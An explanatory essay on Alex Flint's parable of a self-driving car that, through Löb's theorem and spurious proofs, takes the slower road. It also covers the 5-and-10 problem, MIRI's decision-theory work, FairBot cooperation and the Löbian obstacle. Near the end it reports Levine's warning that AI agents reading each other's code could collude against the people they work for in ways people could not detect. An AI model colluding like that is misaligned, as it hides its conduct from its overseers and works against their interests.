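# Alex Flint's parable of the unreliable autonomous car

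## What happens in the story, and what logic does it use?

The parable of the unreliable autonomous car is a short story about a self-driving car that takes the slower of two roads. The car is programmed only to reach its destination as early as possible. Its map is accurate and every step of its reasoning is valid, yet it arrives an hour later than it could have.

Alex Flint, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), published the story on the web forum LessWrong in 2021 as "Agency and the unreliable autonomous car". Flint describes the post as an attempt to "explain the basic Löb situation with the 5-and-10 problem". The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle about an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses it to illustrate how hard it is for an agent to reason about its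 own possible actions. "Löb" refers to the logician Martin Löb, whose 1955 theorem is mainly responsible for what goes wrong in the story. Flint estimated that the technical argument had about an 85% chance of being correct.

### The car's procedure

The car's designers, who are alien engineers, have given it a map of the roads and an accurate description of its own decision procedure. The car can therefore work out what its program would do in any circumstances without being in them. A passenger gets in and names a destination, and the car has to choose between two routes, FAST, which would get there at 1pm, and SLOW, which would get there at 2pm.

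1. List the possible routes. Today there are two, FAST and SLOW.
2. List the possible arrival times: 1pm, 2pm and 3pm.
3. Write down every sentence of the form "if FAST is taken I arrive at such a time, and if SLOW is taken I arrive at such a time". With three times for each of two routes, that makes nine sentences.
4. Shuffle the nine sentences into a random order.
5. Take the sentences one by one and search for a proof of each, using the car's model of the world as the starting assumptions. Give up on a sentence when no proof of up to one million characters exists.
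6. At the first proof found, stop searching and take the route to which the proved sentence gives the earlier time.

Without the length limit, the search might never end. Flint revised step 5 after a reader's criticism. In the first version of the post, the car looked for a proof that each sentence was *consistent* with its model.

Each of the nine sentences, if the car proves it first, settles the choice in the way this grid shows:

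| | SLOW arrives at 1pm | SLOW arrives at 2pm | SLOW arrives at 3pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FAST arrives at 1pm** | tie | FAST | FAST |
| **FAST arrives at 2pm** | SLOW | tie | FAST |
| **FAST arrives at 3pm** | SLOW | SLOW | tie |

The procedure has no rule for ties, but the story doesn't need one. Anyone with the map would expect the car to prove the middle sentence of the top row, which gives both times correctly, and to take FAST.

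Flint asks in the post why the car doesn't just estimate a time for each route and pick the smaller, but he mostly sets the question aside, since the story is about what follows from the design and not why anyone would choose it. One reason to choose it is that a car's own programming affects its arrival time as much as the roads do. A car that takes right turns very slowly, for example, should prefer a route with few of them. A designer could write a special rule about right turns, or could let the car examine its own program and find out what slows it down. When a reader couldn't see what the engineers were after, Flint replied that the method sounds natural in the abstract: for each action, look for a proof of what it leads to, then take the action with the best result.

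In the story the shuffle happens to put this sentence first:

> **P**: if FAST is taken I arrive at 3pm, and if SLOW is taken I arrive at 2pm.

The car now starts looking for a proof of P. The reader needs a few short pieces of logic to follow what it finds.

### "If" in formal logic

In ordinary speech, "if I take FAST, I arrive at 3pm" asserts some connection between the road and the time. The "if" of formal logic, which logicians call material implication, asserts much less. "If A then B" means only "A is false, or B is true, or both". Its truth depends on nothing except whether A is true and whether B is true:

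| The car takes FAST | The car arrives at 3pm | "If FAST is taken, I arrive at 3pm" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true |
| yes | no | **false** |
| no | yes | true |
| no | no | true |

The last two rows matter most because they cover the cases where the car does not take FAST. In those cases, the sentence is true no matter when the car arrives. One reader of the post complained that by this standard the car might as well conclude that pigs will fly if it takes FAST. That sentence would indeed also be true, as long as the car doesn't take FAST.

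Mathematicians have good reason to accept this, because they want "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" to hold for every number, including 3 and 6. That requires the conditional to count as true whenever its first half is false. The convention causes little trouble for statements about numbers, which nobody chooses, but it gives odder results for statements about one's own actions. P looks false to anyone with the map, because FAST gets there at 1pm. Read as material implication, though, P is false if the car takes FAST and true if it takes SLOW.

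### Truth, proof and soundness

P is a claim about roads and clocks. The claim that *there is a proof of P*, written □P, is instead about strings of symbols. It means that at least one possible string is a proof of P by the rules of the formal system the car uses.

Kurt Gödel showed how to express claims like □P inside arithmetic. He gave every symbol, sentence and proof a code number. A computer can then check by calculation whether one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another, and an arithmetical formula can express this relation between the two numbers. □P abbreviates "some number codes a proof of P". The philosopher Graham Priest remarks in Inference (2021) that the idea is no longer so unfamiliar, now that computers store programs as binary numbers.

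P can be true when □P is false, and the reverse can also happen. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that, for any consistent system whose axioms a computer could recognise, some true sentences of arithmetic have no proof in that system. A system with a false axiom proves at least one false sentence. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency, which is only the absence of contradictions. For example, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, produces a system that is consistent but not sound.

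The car's system is sound because its starting assumptions are all true in the story and its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. Those assumptions are the facts of arithmetic, the road map and the text of the car's own program. So a false belief cannot explain the car's mistake.

### How a program can reason about itself

□P affects the choice of route only because the car's program acts on proofs, and the car can take this into account only if it can reason about its own program. Some readers of the post doubted that this was possible. One objected that nothing can contain a perfect model of itself and still have room for anything else. Flint agreed that this is true of a model that tracks every atom, but answered that engineers build digital computers so that people can predict their behavior without tracking atoms. The program text is enough for that, and a program can contain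 its own text.

That last claim sounds as if it must lead to an infinite regress, with the text containing a copy of the text, which contains a further copy. A standard trick avoids the regress. Consider this instruction:

> Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up writing out the instruction itself. Programmers use the same construction to write programs that print their own source code, and a program that can produce its own source can also prove theorems about it without running itself. A person who reads step 6 of the car's procedure knows what the car will do if it finds a proof of P, without simulating the search, and the car can work this out from the text in the same way. Flint noted in the discussion that the search is a plain loop through candidate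 proofs, so the car doesn't have to simulate itself.

Sentences of arithmetic can refer to themselves in much the same way. For any property that a formula can express, Gödel's construction gives a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Gödel used the property "is not provable" to prove his incompleteness theorems. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, and the answer led to Löb's theorem.

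### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and let P be any sentence in its language. The theorem is:

> If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The arrow is material implication. The proof uses three facts about provability that hold for Peano arithmetic and stronger systems. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* presents both the facts and the proof.

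- **Condition 1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A. (A computer can check a proof, and T can reproduce the check.)
- **Condition 2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). (Put a proof of "if A then B" next to a proof of A, add one line, and the result is a proof of B.)
- **Condition 3.** T proves □A → □□A. (This is condition 1 again, now proved inside T. Verifying it takes about a dozen tedious pages.)

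Gödel's construction gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P ("if S is provable, then P"). If T proves □P → P, then T also proves the following lines.

1. S → (□S → P), by the construction of S.
2. □S → □(□S → P), from line 1 by conditions 1 and 2.
3. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 2 by condition 2.
4. □S → □□S, by condition 3.
5. □S → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □P → P, by supposition.
7. □S → P, from lines 5 and 6.
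8. S, because line 7 is the very statement to which S is equivalent.
9. □S, from line 8 by condition 1.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument doesn't depend on what P is about. The answer to Henkin's question follows immediately. His sentence H is equivalent to □H, so T proves □H → H, and therefore T proves H.

The reasoning resembles Curry's paradox, which Haskell Curry published in 1942. If we replace "provable" with "true" and let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists", a similar argument proves that Santa Claus exists. The paradox works for every conclusion because "if A is true, then A" seems to hold for every A without proof. The corresponding step in Löb's theorem, line 6, has to be proved.

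Löb's theorem requires a proof of □P → P, and it is easy to forget that the truth of that sentence isn't enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set a puzzle about this in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. Suppose someone misreads the theorem as saying that □P → P *implies* P, and let P be "2 = 1". Arithmetic has no proof that 2 = 1, so □P is false, which makes □P → P true by the table above. On the misreading, 2 = 1 follows. The error appears at line 9, because Condition 1 allows a box in front of a sentence only if T has proved it outright, not if it merely follows from a hypothesis.

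### Why the theorem is surprising

"If T proves P, then P" seems like a harmless claim about a trustworthy system T. If T is sound, every sentence of this form is true, so one would expect T to prove all of them, or at least many.

A mathematician will agree that if Peano arithmetic proves an open conjecture about whole numbers, then the conjecture is true, even without knowing whether it is true. But by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if the conjecture is provable, then it is true" only if it proves the conjecture itself. In that case the conditional is trivial, since any conditional with a true second half is true. As Priest puts the result in Inference, the provable instances are just those where the sentence itself is provable.

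Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P amounts to "there is no proof that 0 = 1", which is T's statement of its own consistency. If T proved that statement, it would also prove 0 = 1. Yudkowsky explains in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* that a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent.

Priest argues that the instances of □P → P seem true by the meaning of "prove", so a good axiom system for arithmetic should prove them. Some systems do, but they contain contradictions, which they keep from spreading by giving up modus ponens, the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Flint's car keeps the ordinary rules, so it can also use Löb's theorem as a method of proof. Anyone who establishes □P → P without first having a proof of P can be sure that a proof of P exists.

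## Why does the car take the slow road, and is the proof right?

By Löb's theorem, the car's system proves P if it proves □P → P. It can prove □P → P, even though P gives the wrong time for FAST, because the car's program uses proofs to choose a road. A proof of P would send the car down SLOW, and P is true whenever the car takes SLOW.

### The derivation

Flint tells this part as a series of things that the car "saw". In numbered lines it is short.

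1. Suppose □P, that is, suppose that a proof of P exists.
2. P is first in the shuffled list, so the car searches for P before anything else and finds the proof.
3. P gives SLOW the earlier time (2pm against 3pm), so the car takes SLOW.
4. According to the map, it arrives at 2pm.
5. So "if SLOW is taken, I arrive at 2pm" holds, because its second half is true.
6. The car takes only one road, so it does not take FAST.
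7. So "if FAST is taken, I arrive at 3pm" holds, because its first half is false.
8. Lines 5 and 7 together are P.
9. Lines 1 to 8 lead from □P to P, so the car's system proves □P → P.
10. By Löb's theorem, the car's system proves P.

The search then turns up a proof of P, the car takes SLOW, and the passenger arrives at 2pm instead of 1pm.

Line 1 supposes □P, meaning that P is provable, not P itself. Supposing P and then deriving P would show only that P → P, which is trivially true of every sentence. Supposing □P is useful because the car's program reacts to proofs.

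Line 2 assumes two things. The first is that the car knows how the shuffle came out. A program's text doesn't contain the result of a random shuffle, so the car needs that result as an extra starting assumption, which the story allows. The second is that the proof fits within one million characters, which is much harder to establish.

Flint's narrator describes the car deriving □P → P, discarding it as "of no further use", and searching on, perhaps for aeons, until it finds P. The program actually goes through strings of characters and checks whether each one is a proof of P, so the car doesn't have to come up with the supposition in line 1 or be programmed with Löb's theorem. A proof of P only has to exist, and the proof of Löb's theorem shows how to construct one by writing out lines 1 to 9 in the formal language and then adding the steps that lead from □P → P to P.

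### Is P false?

P is true because the car takes SLOW. The narrator says P is false, but if that were right, the car's system would have proved a falsehood, which a sound system can't do.

One reader looked for the mistake in step 3 of the procedure, where the car writes down its nine sentences, and noticed that the proof uses a fact they leave out, namely that taking one road rules out the other. Given that fact, and given that the car takes one of the two roads, P amounts to "either I take FAST and arrive at 3pm, or I take SLOW and arrive at 2pm". The passenger could fully agree with that at the end of the trip, but it gives no information about how long FAST would have taken.

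The error is in step 6, which reads a true material implication as a counterfactual. The program compares 3pm with 2pm as though each were a forecast for its road. That comparison needs a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if the car took FAST, even on a day when it won't. The counterfactual "if the car took FAST, it would arrive at 3pm" is false, and the car has not proved it.

A commenter on the post similarly argued that the programmers wrote "IF X THEN Y" when they meant "if X, then Y happens", and asked why this was more interesting than any other programming error. Flint had already replied to the complaint about flying pigs that the point was "very much the crux of the issue". The commenter is right that it is a programming error, but it is hard to catch because an engineer who checked every sentence the car proved against the actual roads and travel times would find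 them all true.

### The other eight sentences

P came first by chance. To see how much depends on that, we can write each sentence as a pair of times, the first for FAST and the second for SLOW. P is then (3, 2), and the correct sentence is (1, 2).

Whether a pair is true depends only on the road the car takes. If the car takes FAST, the half about SLOW is automatically true, and the pair is true if its first number is 1. If the car takes SLOW, the pair is true if its second number is 2. So when a pair comes first in the list, it only has to give the right time for the road it would make the car take.

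| Pair in first place | Road it would make the car take | True if the car takes that road? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | FAST | yes | proof from the map; the car takes FAST |
| (1, 3) | FAST | yes | proof by Löb's theorem; the car takes FAST |
| (3, 2), which is P | SLOW | yes | proof by Löb's theorem; the car takes SLOW |
| (1, 1) | tie | only if ties go to FAST | FAST, or no proof |
| (2, 2) | tie | only if ties go to SLOW | SLOW, or no proof |
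| (2, 1) | SLOW | no | no proof |
| (2, 3) | FAST | no | no proof |
| (3, 1) | SLOW | no | no proof |
| (3, 3) | tie | no | no proof |

Both times are wrong in the last four pairs. If the car acted on any of these pairs, that pair would be false, so a sound system never proves them. The two pairs above them depend on a rule for ties, which the post doesn't give.

The pair (1, 3) puts SLOW an hour later than the map does, and the car proves it by the derivation above with the roads swapped. A proof of (1, 3) would send the car down FAST, so it would not take SLOW, so anything follows "if SLOW is taken". The passenger arrives at 1pm, but the car's reasoning is as bad as it was with P. It gets the right answer only because the pair happened to favor the right road.

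The route therefore depends on the shuffle. With the same map and destination, the car can take FAST one day and SLOW the next, and P will come first on about one day in nine.

The table covers only first place. Suppose (2, 3) comes first and P second. A proof of P then sends the car down SLOW only if the search for (2, 3) has already failed, since a proof of (2, 3) would have sent it down FAST. To get from line 1 to line 3, the car would have to prove that (2, 3) has no proof of one million characters or fewer.

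A forum post called *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* turns this into an objection to the whole argument. The post argues that an agent that acts on the first useful proof it finds can't predict its action just from the existence of a proof, because it might find a rival proof first. An agent that looks for only one particular sentence avoids this difficulty, but then its designers have more or less built it to take the $5, so it is no surprise when it does. The objection doesn't apply to Flint's car when P is first on the list, because the car searches for one sentence at a time, so no rival proof can interrupt, and the sentence was picked by chance. The objection does have real force when P is further down the list.

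It seems to be unknown whether the car has a short enough proof that the earlier search fails. It can't argue that (2, 3) is false and therefore has no proof, because that relies on the soundness of its own system, which it can't prove. It could check every string of up to one million characters, but writing out that check would take far more than one million characters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about each other, with a limit k on the length of proofs. It presents computer-checked results for many pairs of programs and traces the undecided cases to one open problem: whether a system can prove, in length k or less, that a given false sentence has no proof of length k or less. The car with (2, 3) ahead of P needs a proof of this kind.

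### What readers objected to

The most damaging criticism came from a commenter, JBlack, who pointed out that the search for consistency proofs in the first version of the post can't succeed. Adding a sentence to an inconsistent system leaves it inconsistent, so a proof that the car's system plus P is consistent would also show that the system alone is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The car would have checked all nine sentences, found no proof, and never set off. If the system were inconsistent, the car might find a proof, but then, as JBlack said, it would be no surprise if the car went the wrong way.

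The correction that Flint made in response matters a good deal, since the original procedure would not have produced the story's ending.

JBlack had also called the system unsound, arguing that the car in effect adds a rule of the form "if P is provably consistent, assume P". A sentence and its negation can each be consistent with the axioms, so such a rule could let the car assume both. Flint answered that the car has no such rule, and that after the correction it also has no rule "if P is provable, then P". It derives □P → P for this particular P from the way its program behaves. He added that this works only for sentences that come true when the car acts on them. The table supports this, since the car can't derive □P → P for (2, 1) or (3, 3).

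JBlack thought the new version was much better but still found it unclear how the car reasons about itself, and suspected that the meaning of "proof" might shift during the argument. This is a fair concern, because Löb's theorem applies only if the □ in line 1 refers to the system in which the car carries out lines 1 to 9. The story meets this condition, because the car searches for proofs from the same model of the world that it uses to reason about its program. But the post describes that model only in English, not as a set of axioms.

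Another reader thought that the derivation proved less than Flint said. On this view, line 7 should read "if SLOW is taken, then (if FAST is taken, I arrive at 3pm)", and all the car has shown is that P and "SLOW is taken" are equivalent, with neither of them proved. The equivalence is correct, and it follows from the map. But the car has a second fact, which comes from its program: if P has a proof, the car takes SLOW. Put the two together and the result is

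□P → SLOW is taken → P.

At this point the car still hasn't proved P, as the reader said. But it has proved □P → P, and by Löb's theorem that is enough to prove P.

The reader who doubted that anything can contain a perfect model of itself also argued that a machine with limited resources needs more of them to predict its own computation than to carry it out. Flint replied that a computer can load its own circuit diagram, turn a question about the circuit into a logic problem, and devote its full capacity to solving it. He also said that a better self-model wouldn't have saved the car, and the derivation supports him. It uses only the facts that the car searches for P first and takes the road that is better according to P. More detail about the car's circuits or the temperature of its processor wouldn't change any of the ten lines.

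### Is one million characters enough?

JBlack's remaining point was that Löb's theorem assumes proofs can be any length, while the car gives up after one million characters. The theorem guarantees that P has a proof, but not that the proof is short enough for the car to find. Line 2 has a similar gap, because a proof of P that was too long wouldn't affect the car's choice. Flint agreed that the case with a limit "gets a bit more finicky" and referred to a paper by Andrew Critch, which he said he hadn't looked into very much.

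Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. The Journal of Symbolic Logic published it three years later, as Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, describes a theorem that applies to real software such as automated theorem provers. Instead of one sentence P, it deals with a family of sentences P(k), one for each whole number k, and with a limit f(k) on the length of proofs. In outline:

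> Suppose the system proves that, for every k above some number, if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then P(k) is true. Then there is a number k̂ such that the system proves P(k) for every k above k̂.

The theorem requires the limit f(k) to grow fast enough as k increases, because each step in the proof of Löb's theorem now uses up characters. For example, turning a proof of a sentence into a proof that the sentence *has* a proof makes it longer, and the limit has to allow for the extra length. The system also has to be able to carry out such steps with a manageable increase in length.

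To apply this to the story, we can consider a range of cars, one for each limit k, and let P(k) be the sentence P for the car with limit k. Lines 1 to 9 still hold if "a proof exists" becomes "a proof of at most k characters exists", since those are exactly the proofs that this car would find. The system therefore has a single proof that P(k) holds for every k above some k̂. A proof for one particular car needs little more than this general proof and the digits of k, so its length grows far more slowly than k. When k is large enough, the proof fits within the car's limit, and the car finds it and takes SLOW.

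Critch used the theorem in the same way for a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of FairBot cooperate once the limit is large enough. In a blog post on the result, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concluded that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness".

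The published proof had a gap. Levine (2026) reports in *Math for AI safety* that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found it while checking a list of open problems. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026, and a version of the theorem now has a proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

Neither the original theorem nor the corrected one gives a figure for k̂, so "large enough" could mean ten thousand characters or ten billion. Levine lists an open problem for mathematicians, which is to find how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long. Levine writes that a good upper bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first step, Levine suggests running a length-limited search in a weak system for two actual programs and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

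The post doesn't show that one million characters is enough for the car's proof, and nobody has written the proof out and counted. Flint's confidence of about 85% in the technical argument seems reasonable for the story as he tells it. If the car searched for P with no limit, the argument would be an ordinary application of Löb's theorem and would deserve more confidence. If the limit were very large, Critch's theorem would support the argument.

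If one million characters turned out to be too few to prove P, the car would go on to the next sentence, and the passenger would benefit. The proof of (1, 2) from the map is short, so a car with a limit of a few thousand characters could well find it and none of the Löbian proofs, and it would take FAST.

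## Where did the problem come from, and what did MIRI and Flint conclude from it?

The car's way of choosing a road goes back to 2010, when Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, described a program that picks its actions by searching for proofs about itself. Slepnev wanted to make precise updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed in 2009. Roughly, under this theory, an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. Applying the theory requires working out what would follow from each possible output of the agent's algorithm. Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module", which Slepnev replaced with a search for proofs.

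### Why build an agent that reads its own code?

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Slepnev treats the world as a program, world(), that calls another program, agent(), and returns a payoff. The agent can read the text of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". It then returns the action with the largest payoff it has proved.

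Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to take both. The world program calls agent() twice, once when the predictor fills the box and once when the player chooses. The agent easily proves that taking only the closed box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes only the closed box.

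A reader asked what this added to a simpler method, which tries each action in turn by substituting it for every call to agent(), runs the world program, and chooses the action with the best outcome. The reply was "Admittedly, not much", at least for worlds like this one. The methods differ when the world also contains agent2(), a program that is written differently from agent() but always returns the same value. The simpler method leaves agent2() unchanged, whereas an agent that reasons about its own code can prove that the two programs return the same value and take that into account.

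MIRI's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes the same case with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. The programs always make the same choice, so either both cooperate or both betray each other, and they do better by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that searches for proofs doesn't need a list of its copies, because it finds every place where its algorithm affects the outcome through the proofs.

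Slepnev also argued that self-knowledge would not harm this agent. If the agent could prove that it would not return some action, it could also prove that returning that action would yield an enormous payoff, since anything follows from a statement it has proved false. It would then return the action for that payoff, and its formal system would have proved a falsehood. This argument relies on the agent collecting its proofs and choosing the action with the largest payoff, so it doesn't cover an agent like Flint's car, which stops at the first proof.

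A reader almost immediately noticed a problem in a similar case. Suppose action 1 pays 1000 and action 2 pays 5, and an agent relies on a module to estimate the probability of each conditional. The module assigns near certainty to the conditionals that action 1 pays 1 and that action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 2, and both conditionals come out true, just as P does when the car takes SLOW. Someone replied in the thread that such a module can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time".

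### The proof supplier

Benja Fallenstein, later a MIRI researcher, was the first to point out that spurious proofs could mislead an updateless agent in this way. These are valid proofs that an action has a bad result, but they hold only because the agent doesn't take the action. Two other forum members asked for a worked example, and Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

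The world in this example pays 5 if the agent returns action 1, and 10 otherwise. The agent doesn't search for proofs. A separate program supplies one, and the agent checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. If not, it decides by some other method. The supplier looks for a proof of one sentence only:

> **X**: if the agent returns 1, the world pays 5, and if the agent returns anything else, the world pays at most 5.

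If X has a proof, the supplier finds it, and the agent accepts it and returns 1, which makes X true. The formal system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent gets 5 when it could have had 10, even though the proof it checked was valid.

Vladimir Nesov, who had worked on the same ideas, commented that the only difference between the supplier and an ordinary proof search is that the supplier ignores honest proofs. Flint's shuffle produces the same effect by chance, because when P comes first, the car passes over every honest proof it finds until it has finished looking for P.

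cousin_it warned that a designer who avoids hostile suppliers could still build a bad one by accident. Suppose the world runs a long computation before it pays the 10. A proof that the better action pays 10 has to cover that whole computation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it only has to show that the agent won't take that action. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious one first. If the branch with the long computation paid 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice for the wrong reason, as Flint's car does when it proves that SLOW arrives at 3pm.

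One commenter considered an agent that goes through all proofs, shortest first, and acts on the first useful one, and asked whether someone could write a world in which this agent is certain to find a spurious proof first. Slepnev didn't know.

### The five-dollar bill and the ten-dollar bill

By 2014 the puzzle had its current name, "the 5-and-10 problem", which Benson-Tilsen (2014) uses in the MIRI technical report *UDT with Known Search Order*. He traces the problem to what the agent knows about its own search. The report describes an agent that tests possible payoffs for each bill in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. By a theorem in the report, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the ten-dollar bill is below both $5 and the first payoff it tests for the five-dollar bill. An agent that starts with $0 for the ten and $5 for the five therefore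 wrongly takes the $5. As with the car, the order of the search decides the outcome, but here the order is fixed in advance, and the length of a proof doesn't matter because the agent can consult an oracle that tells it whether a proof exists.

The best-known version of the problem is in *Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), which contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, seeing it through a screen and acting on it through a controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to results. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and her choice is a fact about that world. Since she will make only one choice, it isn't obvious what it means for her to pick the best of several. An embedded agent, like Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about and can reason about itself.

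To show how badly this can go, the paper gives two short programs that can refer to each other's text. In words:

- **Universe.** If the agent returns 10, pay $10. If it returns 5, pay $5.
- **Agent.** Spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I return 5 the universe pays x, and if I return 10 it pays y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If a proof turns up in which x is larger than y, return 5. Otherwise return 10.

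With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, because it finds a proof, by Löb's theorem, that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10 by default.

The word "always" depends on a feature that the program has and Flint's car lacks. A proof of the correct payoffs, x = 5 and y = 10, doesn't stop the search, because x isn't larger than y. Only three of the nine sentences could make the agent return 5. In two of them, the five-dollar bill pays $10, which would be false as soon as the agent acted on it, so a sound system doesn't prove them. The third is the spurious sentence, so no other proof can stop the search first.

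| | cousin_it's agent and supplier | Demski and Garrabrant's agent | Flint's car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences whose proof can decide the choice | X only | only those that favor the $5 | any of the nine without a tie |
| What happens without a proof | some other method | takes the $10 | no rule |
| Final choice | the 5 | the $5, given enough search | depends on the shuffle |

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making $10 the default, since only that biases the agent toward the $5. They then describe a fairer agent that takes whichever bill a proof favors, which is essentially the car's design. If the agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the non-spurious proof is very short. But they say the shortest proof will be spurious if one replaces the universe with a program that provably behaves the same but is much harder to predict. That would answer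 the question Slepnev left open in 2012. However, they don't give a derivation, and a derivation would have to deal with the rival proofs that cause difficulty when P isn't first in the car's list.

### What MIRI wanted from the puzzle

The puzzle of the agent with the two bills interests Demski and Garrabrant because it shows a gap in the theory of choice even where the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum of money. Nobody at MIRI proposed to build this agent, and Demski and Garrabrant write that their reason for studying agents that know their own actions is not a worry that future machines will run into trouble when they infer what they are about to do.

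The missing piece is a theory of counterfactuals. Material implication can't serve as one, as the car's mistake shows, and neither can conditional probability. The probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the ten-dollar bill is the probability that it takes the bill and gets $10, divided by the probability that it takes the bill. If the agent is certain that it won't take the bill, both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

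People asked what would happen if they took the $5 instead of the $10 may give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind!" This does no harm, because the absurd prediction is about the worse bill and they still take the $10. A formal agent can instead make an absurd prediction about the better bill. It takes the $5, knows that it will, and the prediction about the $10 keeps it from switching.

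Soares and Fallenstein argue that the problem matters for AI safety because tests show how a system behaves in the situations its programmers thought of, but a very capable system will meet others. To have confidence in its decisions there, they say, one needs to understand why its method of deciding should work at all. That requires an exact statement of what a good decision is, even if no computer could run the ideal procedure. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, MIRI also favored such problems early on because they were concrete enough to make progress on right away, while most safety work is hard to start before anyone has a working design for a smarter-than-human system.

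Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge a weak point in the argument. Asking what would happen if a program gave an output that it provably doesn't give is asking about a logical impossibility, and they say it isn't clear that such questions are meaningful. If the questions are meaningless, the theory MIRI wanted doesn't exist.

### Trust and cooperation

Löb's theorem plays two other parts in the same research that are easy to confuse with the five-and-ten problem. One concerns trust. Suppose an agent wants to hand its work to a successor that will cross a bridge whenever it proves the bridge safe. The agent would first like to prove "if my successor proves that the bridge is safe, then it is safe". If both use the same formal system, this sentence has the form □P → P, and by Löb's theorem the system proves it only if it also proves P. The agent would therefore have to do all its successor's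 proofs in advance. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's result, as the essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* states it, is that an agent can trust only reasoners whose formal system is strictly weaker than its own. An agent faces the same difficulty with its own future reasoning.

The car has the opposite problem. Its system does prove □P → P, because a proof of P would change which road the car takes, whereas a proof that a bridge is safe doesn't affect the bridge.

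In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to get around the obstacle by using agents that reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such agents. They sketch a proof that an updateless agent that chooses its entire plan in one step never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its payoff depends only on its outward behavior. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once has no later decisions to trust. For agents that decide step by step, they must also assume, in effect, that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their formulas use the expected payoff given that the agent takes an action, which makes sense only if the agent doesn't already know what it will do. The paper therefore makes some progress on trust, but it excludes the situation that causes the five-and-ten problem.

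Löb's theorem also explains how some programs can cooperate. FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, cooperates with a copy of itself for nearly the same reason that the car takes SLOW. Let P be the statement "both copies cooperate". If P has a proof, each copy finds it and cooperates, so P is true. Löb's theorem then implies that P does have a proof, so both copies cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits Slepnev with the first proof of this result. Earlier programs of this type cooperated only with opponents whose source code was identical to their own, while FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages.

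In this case the self-fulfilling proof is welcome because the sentence it makes true describes a good outcome for both players, though it may not be good for everyone else. Levine recommends the subject to mathematicians as a basis for cooperation between AI agents, but warns that agents able to read each other's code could also collude against the people they work for, in ways people couldn't detect.

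### Flint's lesson

Flint draws a much more practical conclusion in *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car*. The alien engineers weren't logically required to make the car choose routes by proof search, so engineers on Earth should choose another design. The car could estimate each route's arrival time from distance and traffic, then take the faster route. Designers can look at the system from outside, see that it takes the wrong road, and replace it, without having to imagine themselves in the car's place and puzzle over its reasoning.

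This would work for the car in the story. The car could still allow for its own slow right turns, which is presumably what the engineers wanted from self-knowledge. It could simulate its steering and braking programs on each road, with the route fixed, and compare the times. It would leave out only the program that chooses the route, so no proof about that program could affect the estimates. Benson-Tilsen notes that a similar solution exists for the agent with the two bills. It could work out what the universe pays to a simple program that always takes a given bill, and it would get the right answers.

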